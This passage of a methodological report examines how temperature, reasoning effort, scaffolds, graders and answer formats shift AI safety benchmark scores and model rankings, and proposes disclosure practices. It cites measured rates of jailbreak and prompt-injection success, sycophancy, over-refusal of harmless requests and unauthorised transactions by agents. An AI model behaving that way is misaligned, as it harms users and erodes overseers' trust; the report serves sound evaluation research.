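The scaffold seems to have changed the test as well as the models' behaviour. The questions are multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the sub-questions rarely saw the answer options. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, Gringras put the options back and recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost score for four models, but none for Llama 4.

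Changing the answer format also reversed the ranking of the same two models, without map-reduce. Gringras asked 220 questions from five benchmarks in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On all three safety benchmarks among them, scores were higher in open-ended form, by the roughly 5 to 20 points mentioned earlier. On the 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 75.0% in open-ended form. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers with an answer key and open-ended answers with a language model, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the models' answers. These gaps are also less certain than those in the table above because they come from only 70 questions.

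The choice of grader alone could have changed the study's conclusions. An earlier version used a list of keywords to grade refusals, and the current one uses a language model. Gringras compared five exploratory findings under both graders and found that the keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one of the four, the measured rate at which information leaked in a scaffold's intermediate steps was 39.3% with keywords and 4.4% with the language model.

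### Is one overall safety score reliable?

Gringras also calculated $G$ for a composite score that averages results across the four benchmarks and four conditions. $G$ was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be useless or very reliable. The calculation uses only the five models with complete data, which are too few to estimate how much models differ in general. The estimate also varies widely with the choice of data and method. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include all six models, and 0 with the data before exclusions.

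The low estimate of $G$ comes mostly from the interaction between models and benchmarks, which accounted for about 59% of the total variance, rather than from scaffolds. A model can be good at avoiding stereotypes and bad at resisting a user's opinions, so its rank depends on which benchmarks go into the average. Adding benchmarks would therefore raise $G$ more than adding the same number of scaffolds. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would give a $G$ of 0.51, which is still too low to base a release decision on one composite number. Reporting a separate score for each benchmark avoids this problem because it doesn't average different kinds of safety together.

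### Graders, and temperature as a dose

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same theory to AILuminate. MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work. Messing used 141 responses from four commercial models to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Three language models graded each response repeatedly, with several wordings of the grading instructions and several temperatures. Messing estimated how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty of the overall safety score.

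| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Instructions affecting graders differently | 12.4% |

The three sources that involve the grader add up to 73%. The average effects of temperature and instruction wording were negligible. Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three graders, five wordings and eight repeats per response would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

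The temperatures in this analysis were the graders', because the responses were fixed before grading began, so the results don't show that a tested model's temperature is unimportant. The analysis also can't show whether changing the grader would reorder the models. If a strict grader marks every model down equally, that is a configuration effect and the ranking stays the same. Only a grader that is stricter with some models than others could change the ranking, and Messing notes that the framework does not yet estimate that interaction.

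Messing makes a general argument about temperature that also applies to tested models. Evaluators should treat prompt wordings as a random sample, because they usually want a conclusion that holds for all reasonable wordings, including ones they did not try. Averaging over several wordings is the right way to reduce error in that case. Temperature is different because evaluators choose it deliberately, its effects are not linear, and they don't need a conclusion about a randomly chosen temperature. Messing therefore treats temperature as a fixed effect and recommends reporting how the score changes across temperatures alongside the main result.

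The possibility of a reversal is a good reason not to average over temperatures just to get a higher $G$. Suppose model A is safer than B at temperature 0 but more dangerous at 1.0. Their averages might be equal, and averaging over more temperatures would give a more precise estimate of that equality. But to choose the safer model, users who run the models at either temperature would need a separate comparison at each one.

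The argument is weaker for settings that users don't choose, such as batch size and random seeds. An average over typical batches describes what users get, so evaluators can reasonably treat batch size as random.

### How large does a lead need to be?

Whether an interaction reverses a ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Messing estimated the size of one such interaction by reanalysing results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The data covered 17 models and six harnesses, the programs that give an agent its instructions and tools. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap between two models therefore varies from harness to harness with a standard deviation of about $3.5\sqrt{2} = 4.9$ points.

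If the interaction follows a normal distribution, a model that leads by 2 points on average would trail in about 34% of harnesses. A model that leads by 5 points would trail in about 16%, and one that leads by 10 points in about 2%. The published confidence intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing included the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

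Safety rankings show a similar pattern when only the grading instructions change. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked six models under its twelve versions of the instructions. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings was 0.89. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs changed order between two versions of the instructions. Nearly all the reversals were among the four models ranked between the safest and the least safe.

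In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues found an average tau of only 0.16 on XSTest and 0.05 on TruthfulQA. Random orders would average 0. They changed much more than the grading instructions, and their three models were similar in size and average score. Both differences probably contributed to the lower agreement.

Even a large difference in rank can correspond to a small difference in score. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that eight of the 12 models on an accuracy leaderboard reached the top three under at least one configuration. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B, was 11th under the reference configuration and first under another. But it won by three questions, so it could easily have come second or lower with a different set of questions.

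### Rankings when only an inference setting changes

The reversals above are good evidence that a ranking depends on the test procedure as well as the models, especially when the models have similar scores. But most of them came from changes to the prompts, scaffolds, answer formats or scoring, so they are weak evidence that temperature or another inference setting can reverse a ranking by itself.

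At ordinary temperatures, a change of settings appears able to reverse the ranking of two models only when their scores are close. In the study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, changing the temperature and top-p moved a model's attack success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Even if one model's rate rose by 2.5 points while another's fell by 2.5, the two could have swapped places only if they started less than 5 points apart. The ranking was even more stable in *QuantEval* (2026), a test of financial skills, where temperatures from 0 to 0.7 moved the scores of three models by at most 1.7 points, far less than the differences between the models.

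Other studies found that temperature affects some models more than others. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested jailbreaks at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and found "substantial heterogeneity" across models. *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy in which models choose between two responses, found GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B largely stable up to temperature 1.0. Above that, only Mixtral kept its full accuracy. The paper describes the other models' problem as a failure to follow the test's instructions, so they may have stopped giving usable answers rather than become more sycophantic.

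The clearest sign that temperature can reverse a ranking comes from the refusal rates that Howard and colleagues measured on harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Qwen3.8-27B refused more often than the other six models. At temperature 2, it ranked third, behind Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E2B. Three of the 21 pairs of models changed order. By a rough calculation, though, none of the three pairs had a gap at both settings that was clearly too large to be chance. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's 1.8-point lead over Qwen3.5-9B with greedy decoding could be chance, while its 5.2-point deficit at temperature 2 probably isn't. Incoherent text also explains part of Qwen3.8-27B's fall, and few people run models at temperature 2.

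In *SafetyRepro*, changing the numerical precision rarely changed the order of the models. Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of their three models in 18 matched tests, all with greedy decoding. The order was the same at both precisions in 17 of them, but individual scores sometimes changed a lot. In one XSTest configuration, Yi scored 70.5% at 4 bits and 49.8% at 16 bits, though its rank among the three models did not change.

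Changing reasoning settings can also affect two models very differently without changing which one looks safer. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests on computer-use tasks, turning thinking off roughly doubled the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 and raised the rate against Opus 5 about twentyfold, but Opus 5 was still safer. In both coding tests, Sonnet 5 was safer with or without thinking. Two models are too few to show that reversals are rare. Reasoning settings are more likely than temperature to cause reversals because they generally change average scores more.

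To measure the interaction between model and temperature, an evaluator could test several models on the same prompts at a few temperatures, with the same grader and several runs at each temperature. The repeated runs would show how much scores vary by chance, and the interaction would be any difference in how temperature affects the models beyond that variation. The evaluator could then report the gap between each pair of models at each temperature, with a confidence interval. To claim that the ranking of two models reverses, the evaluator would need the interval for their gap to be entirely above zero at one temperature and entirely below zero at another.

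## Which settings should a safety claim name, and what should laboratories report?

A statement such as "this model gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests" can be true under one inference configuration and false under another. Suppose a developer tests a model under the three configurations that its customers use:

| Configuration | Share of use | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 80% | 2% |
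| Low reasoning effort | 15% | 3% |
| High temperature | 5% | 12% |

The developer could report 2% for the default, about 2.7% for the average weighted by use, a range of 2% to 12%, or 12% for the worst setting. All four are correct, and the choice among them depends on the decision the claim is meant to inform.

### The configuration as deployed

One view, which Beyer and colleagues take in their paper on jailbreak research, is that a safety claim should cover only the product as people use it. An estimate of how often users will get harmful answers should therefore come from tests at the product's own settings. Most jailbreak research uses greedy decoding, although chat products usually sample their answers. Greedy decoding also prevents evaluators from reducing noise by averaging results over several answers to each prompt.

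Instructions that the provider adds can matter as much as inference settings. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software and measured the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, with and without a policy telling the models when to ask the user for approval. The policy lowered the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which narrowed the gap between them from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap better indicates what a customer gains by switching models.

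A model "as deployed" can still run in several configurations. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on choosing an effort level, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. A safety claim about such a model should name the effort level and mode it covers, or use results averaged across these settings in proportion to use. Outside evaluators can't calculate that average unless the provider publishes how often customers use each setting.

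This kind of claim is right for deciding whether a hosted product is safe enough for ordinary customers, or predicting how many incidents it will cause. It no longer applies once the provider changes a default setting.

### A declared range of settings

A company that builds a product on someone else's model picks its own settings, so a score at the provider's default may not apply to that product. The company needs a safety claim that holds for every setting it might choose. Developers already make such claims about capabilities. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 system card as stating that Claude Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort level on a coding benchmark.

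A similar safety claim could be that the unsafe rate stays below 3% at all effort levels and at temperatures up to 1. The developer has to state whether every configuration meets the limit or only the average does. In the example above, the unweighted average of the three rates is 5.7%, so a developer could claim "below 6% across the range" based on the average even though the rate at the high-temperature setting is above 6%.

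A declared range of settings is also useful in research, because other researchers will want to use a new defence at settings the original paper did not cover. Researchers who report that a defence makes models safer should therefore test it and the baseline over the same range, and fix that range before they see the results.

### The worst setting a user can choose

Someone seeking harmful help can pick whichever settings work best, so an average over ordinary use is a poor guide to what that person could get. This matters most for models with open weights, because anyone who downloads one can set any temperature, remove the cutoffs on improbable tokens and draw as many responses as the hardware allows. The developer can't withdraw a dangerous setting after release. The provider of a hosted model could stop customers from raising the temperature, which in the example would lower the worst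 case from 12% to 3%.

People can retrain a model with open weights, which can make it more dangerous than any inference setting would. A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore treat the result under the worst inference setting as a lower bound on the risk. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant setting is the one that makes the model most capable, which is more likely to be a large reasoning budget than a high temperature.

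The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true worst case. Suppose a model has a true unsafe rate of 5% under all 20 configurations, and the evaluator tests each with 400 prompts. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 7% on average, even though no configuration is worse than another. The evaluator should therefore retest the configuration that scored worst, with new responses and preferably new prompts, and report the second result.

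### What laboratories and government institutes disclose

Laboratories report some of these settings in recent system cards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the reasoning effort for several alignment tests and 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks. It also states that it ran many of the tests without its production safeguards. In a test with attackers who adapt over several turns, a model passes only if it withstands all $n$ attempts, and OpenAI plots the results for different values of $n$. On a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

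OpenAI also warns readers not to compare most scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. To allow comparisons, it reports older models' scores alongside those of the new model. These scores can come from later versions of the older models, so they may differ from those published at launch. A report should therefore include the version or the date, since a model's name doesn't always identify what an evaluator tested.

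One of the clearest disclosures in the card concerns answer length. Longer responses tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. It publishes the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length, so readers who disagree with the adjustment can undo it. Astra's raw score was 68.2, with an average of 3,185 characters. The penalty is $1.47 \times 1{,}185/500 = 3.5$ points, which gives the adjusted score of 64.7.

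In its September 2026 card, Anthropic states which "configuration" each section evaluated, but it uses the word mainly for safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic sensibly tests something close to the worst case (Mythos) to measure what the model can do, and the deployed product (Fable) to measure what most users will experience.

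Comparisons with competitors are less controlled. Anthropic generally takes other developers' scores from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards. The models may therefore have been tested with different settings, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

The effort level can also differ between results in the same card. According to *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, the Mythos 5 capability results are averages of five trials at maximum effort. The coding results that Digital Applied reproduces from the same card used one level below maximum. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on another benchmark from "max" to "high". Each result in a card therefore needs its own statement of settings.

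Such corrections are useful because readers can see what changed. OpenAI likewise revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card, because the earlier runs used the wrong configuration.

Model cards seem to leave out answer format. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post about an earlier version of Gringras's study, reports that none of the major model cards its author reviewed stated whether questions were multiple-choice or open-ended. The post recommends reporting both formats because safety scores can differ between them, and proposes adding this recommendation to AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

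Government institutes have had the same problems. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes the first joint test by the international network of AI safety institutes, in late 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore got different scores even though they tested the same model on the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They traced this to differences in their token limits and in how their software extracted the answers.

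Some of the institutes' later reports state the setting that matters most for the test. The UK's AISI gives the token budget for its hacking tasks, and the US centre's study of agent hijacking gives success rates for one attempt and for 25 attempts.

Anthropic has a framework for complying with rules such as California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, outside evaluators test different versions of a model, including some without harmlessness training. They should report which version they tested as well as the inference settings.

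### Guidelines for jailbreak research

Beyer and colleagues recommend that papers on attacks and defences use whole datasets, or at least standard subsets, and document details such as numerical precision and the template that formats a chat. They also recommend comparing attacks at the same computing budget or the same success rate, and reporting whether a defence makes the model refuse harmless requests.

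Their own tests show why reports should include such details. They ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several setups a careful researcher might choose. With a system prompt, the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, depending on the chat template, the precision and which tokens the attack could use. Without a system prompt, it succeeded on 47%. Precision is the only inference setting among these, so a report that listed only inference settings would miss most of the variation.

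Beyer and colleagues recommend using at least two widely used graders and providing the code or a full description of how the researchers ran them. They compared two such graders on about 5.3 million responses and found that measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They also recommend having people check a sample of responses, such as 100, whenever a new attack or defence might change the kind of text the grader receives.

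The call to move away from greedy decoding conflicts with common practice. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the default in all three evaluation packages they used. Greedy decoding is still useful for finding software faults, because fewer things vary between runs. But if users will get sampled answers, the published safety score should come from sampled answers too.

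### The GRID card and the choice of range

Li and colleagues propose the GRID card, a one-page disclosure for one model on one benchmark. It has six fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Settings | Prompt template, decoding, number of worked examples, scoring method, precision, and a code that identifies the exact weights |
| Score | The result under those settings |
| Score range | The lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of configurations |
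| Verdict stability | How often two configurations disagree about whether the model passes |
| Ranking stability | How well the order of the models agrees across configurations, if the claim compares models |
| Scope | Everything that the evaluator did not vary |

For verdict stability, they calculate the chance that two different configurations, drawn at random, give different verdicts:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{2n}{n-1}\,p(1-p)$$

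Here $n$ is the number of configurations and $p$ is the share in which the model passes. Mistral 7B's scores on TruthfulQA ranged from 37.3% to 69.5% over 48 configurations. With a pass mark of 50%, it passed in 24 of them, so two randomly chosen configurations would disagree 51% of the time. With a pass mark of 70%, it failed in all 48, so no two would disagree. This result is useful only if the pass mark comes from a real decision, so the thresholds on the card should be ones that someone outside the evaluation has set.

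The GRID card improves on an average alone because it lets readers see how much the result depends on the settings. For current models, it would need a few more entries, such as a reasoning model's effort level and token limits. Li and colleagues suggest that a version for regulators should also cover system prompts, moderation, routing between models, and the version and region of the service.

The most serious weakness is that a developer can choose a favorable range of settings. On TruthfulQA, a developer who declared only the 12 configurations that use probability scoring could truthfully report perfectly stable rankings, although the rankings were close to random across all 48 configurations.

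Li and colleagues tried to limit this freedom in their own study. They allowed a setting only if it had a documented source, such as a benchmark's default or related research, and they recorded the rules in a version-controlled file. But they chose the two sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 0.7, themselves instead of using an existing default, and they decided which comparisons to highlight after seeing the results.

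They conclude that someone other than the developer should govern a card used for regulation. For a hosted model, the range of settings would be less arbitrary if it were based on usage records. It could include, for example, every configuration that accounts for at least 1% of requests, plus any setting that is rare in ordinary use but attractive to attackers. An auditor with access to the records could check the range. Open weights have no such records, so an outside body would have to choose the range itself.

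### Settings pinned in code

A list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues could not fully match the three software packages described in the previous section without editing the installed code.

They also found a fault in an earlier version of their own code. It shortened prompts longer than 2,048 tokens by removing text from the end, so in some prompts with many worked examples, the model never saw the question. The fix removed text from the beginning instead. The average time per configuration rose from about 180 to 430 seconds because the model was now processing prompts of the intended length. Reporting only the template, temperature and number of examples would not have revealed the fault, since these were the same before and after the fix.

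Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing the code they ran, with the exact versions of the software, model and dataset. Li and colleagues plan to release all of these, along with every response and its score. The responses are especially useful because other researchers can regrade them without running the model. Some prompts and responses from safety tests will be too dangerous to publish, but a laboratory can show those to an auditor and still publish the code.

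Shared software would make comparisons easier, but many researchers avoid it. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to toolkits that are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated, and to the lack of academic credit for maintaining them. Requiring everyone to use one package could also spread that package's faults to every result. A more modest rule would require laboratories to publish the code that produced the score and to run at least one configuration in a second package as a check.

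### Settings that providers hide

Published code can't fully specify how a model runs on someone else's server. The provider may change a default, as happened in Gray Swan's runs "without thinking", or ignore the temperature that the evaluator sets. If an evaluator can't control a setting, the report should describe it as "provider default, not adjustable" and give the dates of the test. The evaluator can check whether an adjustable setting works by sending a few open-ended prompts many times at a low and a high value. If the answers vary equally at both, the provider is probably ignoring the setting.

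Providers may also want to keep details such as batching and speculative decoding secret, since these affect their costs. A provider could support a safety claim without revealing them by running the same prompts through its production system and the system used for the safety tests, then publishing an equivalence test of the two scores.

The number of prompts this takes depends on how many labels differ between the systems. For a 90% chance of showing equivalence when the true averages are the same, the provider needs roughly

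$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

prompts, where $d$ is the share of prompts with different labels and $m$ is the margin. If 1% of labels differ and the margin is 1 percentage point, the test takes about 1,100 prompts. If 5% differ, it takes about 5,400. The provider would have to repeat the test after any major change to the serving software, but that is much cheaper than repeating the whole safety evaluation.

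An equivalence test of an average can miss changes that cancel out. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* found one scaffold equivalent to direct use of the models, within a margin of 2 points fixed in advance. The post warns that this aggregate result is misleading, and scaffolds affected some models in opposite ways. A provider should run the test separately for each model and each type of harm.

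### How much would this cost?

Testing 876 prompts under 20 configurations, with one response each, takes 17,520 responses per model. This is affordable for short answers. At 500 tokens per response, the total is about 8.8 million tokens, which would cost about $350 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If the model reasoned for 5,000 tokens each time, the responses would cost about $3,500. Grading adds to this, but a grader's tokens are mostly input, which is cheaper than output.

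Agent tests can be too expensive to run thousands of times. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so 17,520 of them would cost about $175,000. Few outside evaluators could afford that for every model.

An evaluator can save money by testing the default settings thoroughly and the others more lightly. Five responses per prompt at the default and one under each of four alternatives would take 7,884 responses, less than half the full grid. The evaluator could then collect more responses under any alternative that looks worse than the default. This design would miss a problem that appears only when two settings change together, so it needs at least a few combined tests, such as high temperature with low effort.

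In jailbreak research, generating extra responses often adds little computation. According to Beyer and colleagues, a standard GCG attack takes about 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, while writing a 500-token response takes about 500. Twenty responses to the finished attack would add roughly 4%. They also point out that testing on a small, nonstandard subset only shifts computation to other researchers, who have to rerun earlier methods on the same subset to make a fair comparison.

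Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against stricter standards. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts can be enough to reveal a large effect. Machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements. These are good reasons not to require a full report for every exploratory experiment. They are weaker for a release decision, where a laboratory may rely on one score and follow-up studies may come too late to correct it.

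### An example of a minimal report

The report below is an illustration. The model and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At default settings, Model X gives harmful answers to 1.9% of plain harmful requests (95% interval 1.1% to 2.7%) |
| Model and dates | Version 2.1, through the developer's public service, 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Prompts | All 876 requests in the benchmark; English, one turn, open-ended, no system prompt |
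| Default settings | Medium effort; 16,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined; temperature and top-p not adjustable; separate safety filters off |
| Quantity measured | One-shot rate, from five responses per prompt: 83 of 4,380 harmful |
| Stability | At least one harmful response in five for 31 prompts (3.5%); labels changed between runs for 21 prompts (2.4%) |
| Other effort levels, one response per prompt | Low 2.9%, high 1.7%, maximum 1.6% |
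| Worst level, repeated | Low effort with five new responses per prompt: 2.6% |
| Unusable responses | Nine cut off at the default, kept in the total and counted as not harmful; no errors or empty responses |
| Grader | Named model and version at temperature 0, with published instructions |
| Human check at the default | People confirmed 74 of the 83 flagged responses and found nothing harmful in 300 of the others, chosen at random |
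| Serving | Production and test systems compared on 1,500 other prompts: difference 0.1 points, 90% interval −0.3 to 0.5, margin of 1 point fixed in advance |
| Code | Exact version published; dangerous prompts and responses available to auditors |
| Not tested | Other languages, jailbreaks, long conversations, tools, more than five attempts |

This report would require about 14,400 responses, including the serving comparison. It covers the product as deployed and a declared range of effort levels. It doesn't establish the worst case for a persistent attacker, because the evaluator tried only five plain requests per prompt and no jailbreaks.

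The evaluator repeated the low-effort test because 2.9% was the highest of four scores and therefore likely to be too high. The second test used new responses but the same prompts, so it can't correct for prompts that happen to be unusually hard at low effort. The 2.6% figure is therefore an estimate for this benchmark rather than for harmful requests in general.

The human check leaves more uncertainty than the interval in the first row shows. The 74 confirmed responses correspond to a rate of 1.7%. People found nothing harmful in 300 unflagged responses, so probably fewer than 1% of all unflagged responses are harmful. If the share is close to 1%, the true rate on these prompts would be about 2.7%. A laboratory with a limit of 2% would need people to check many more unflagged responses before it could conclude that Model X was below the limit.
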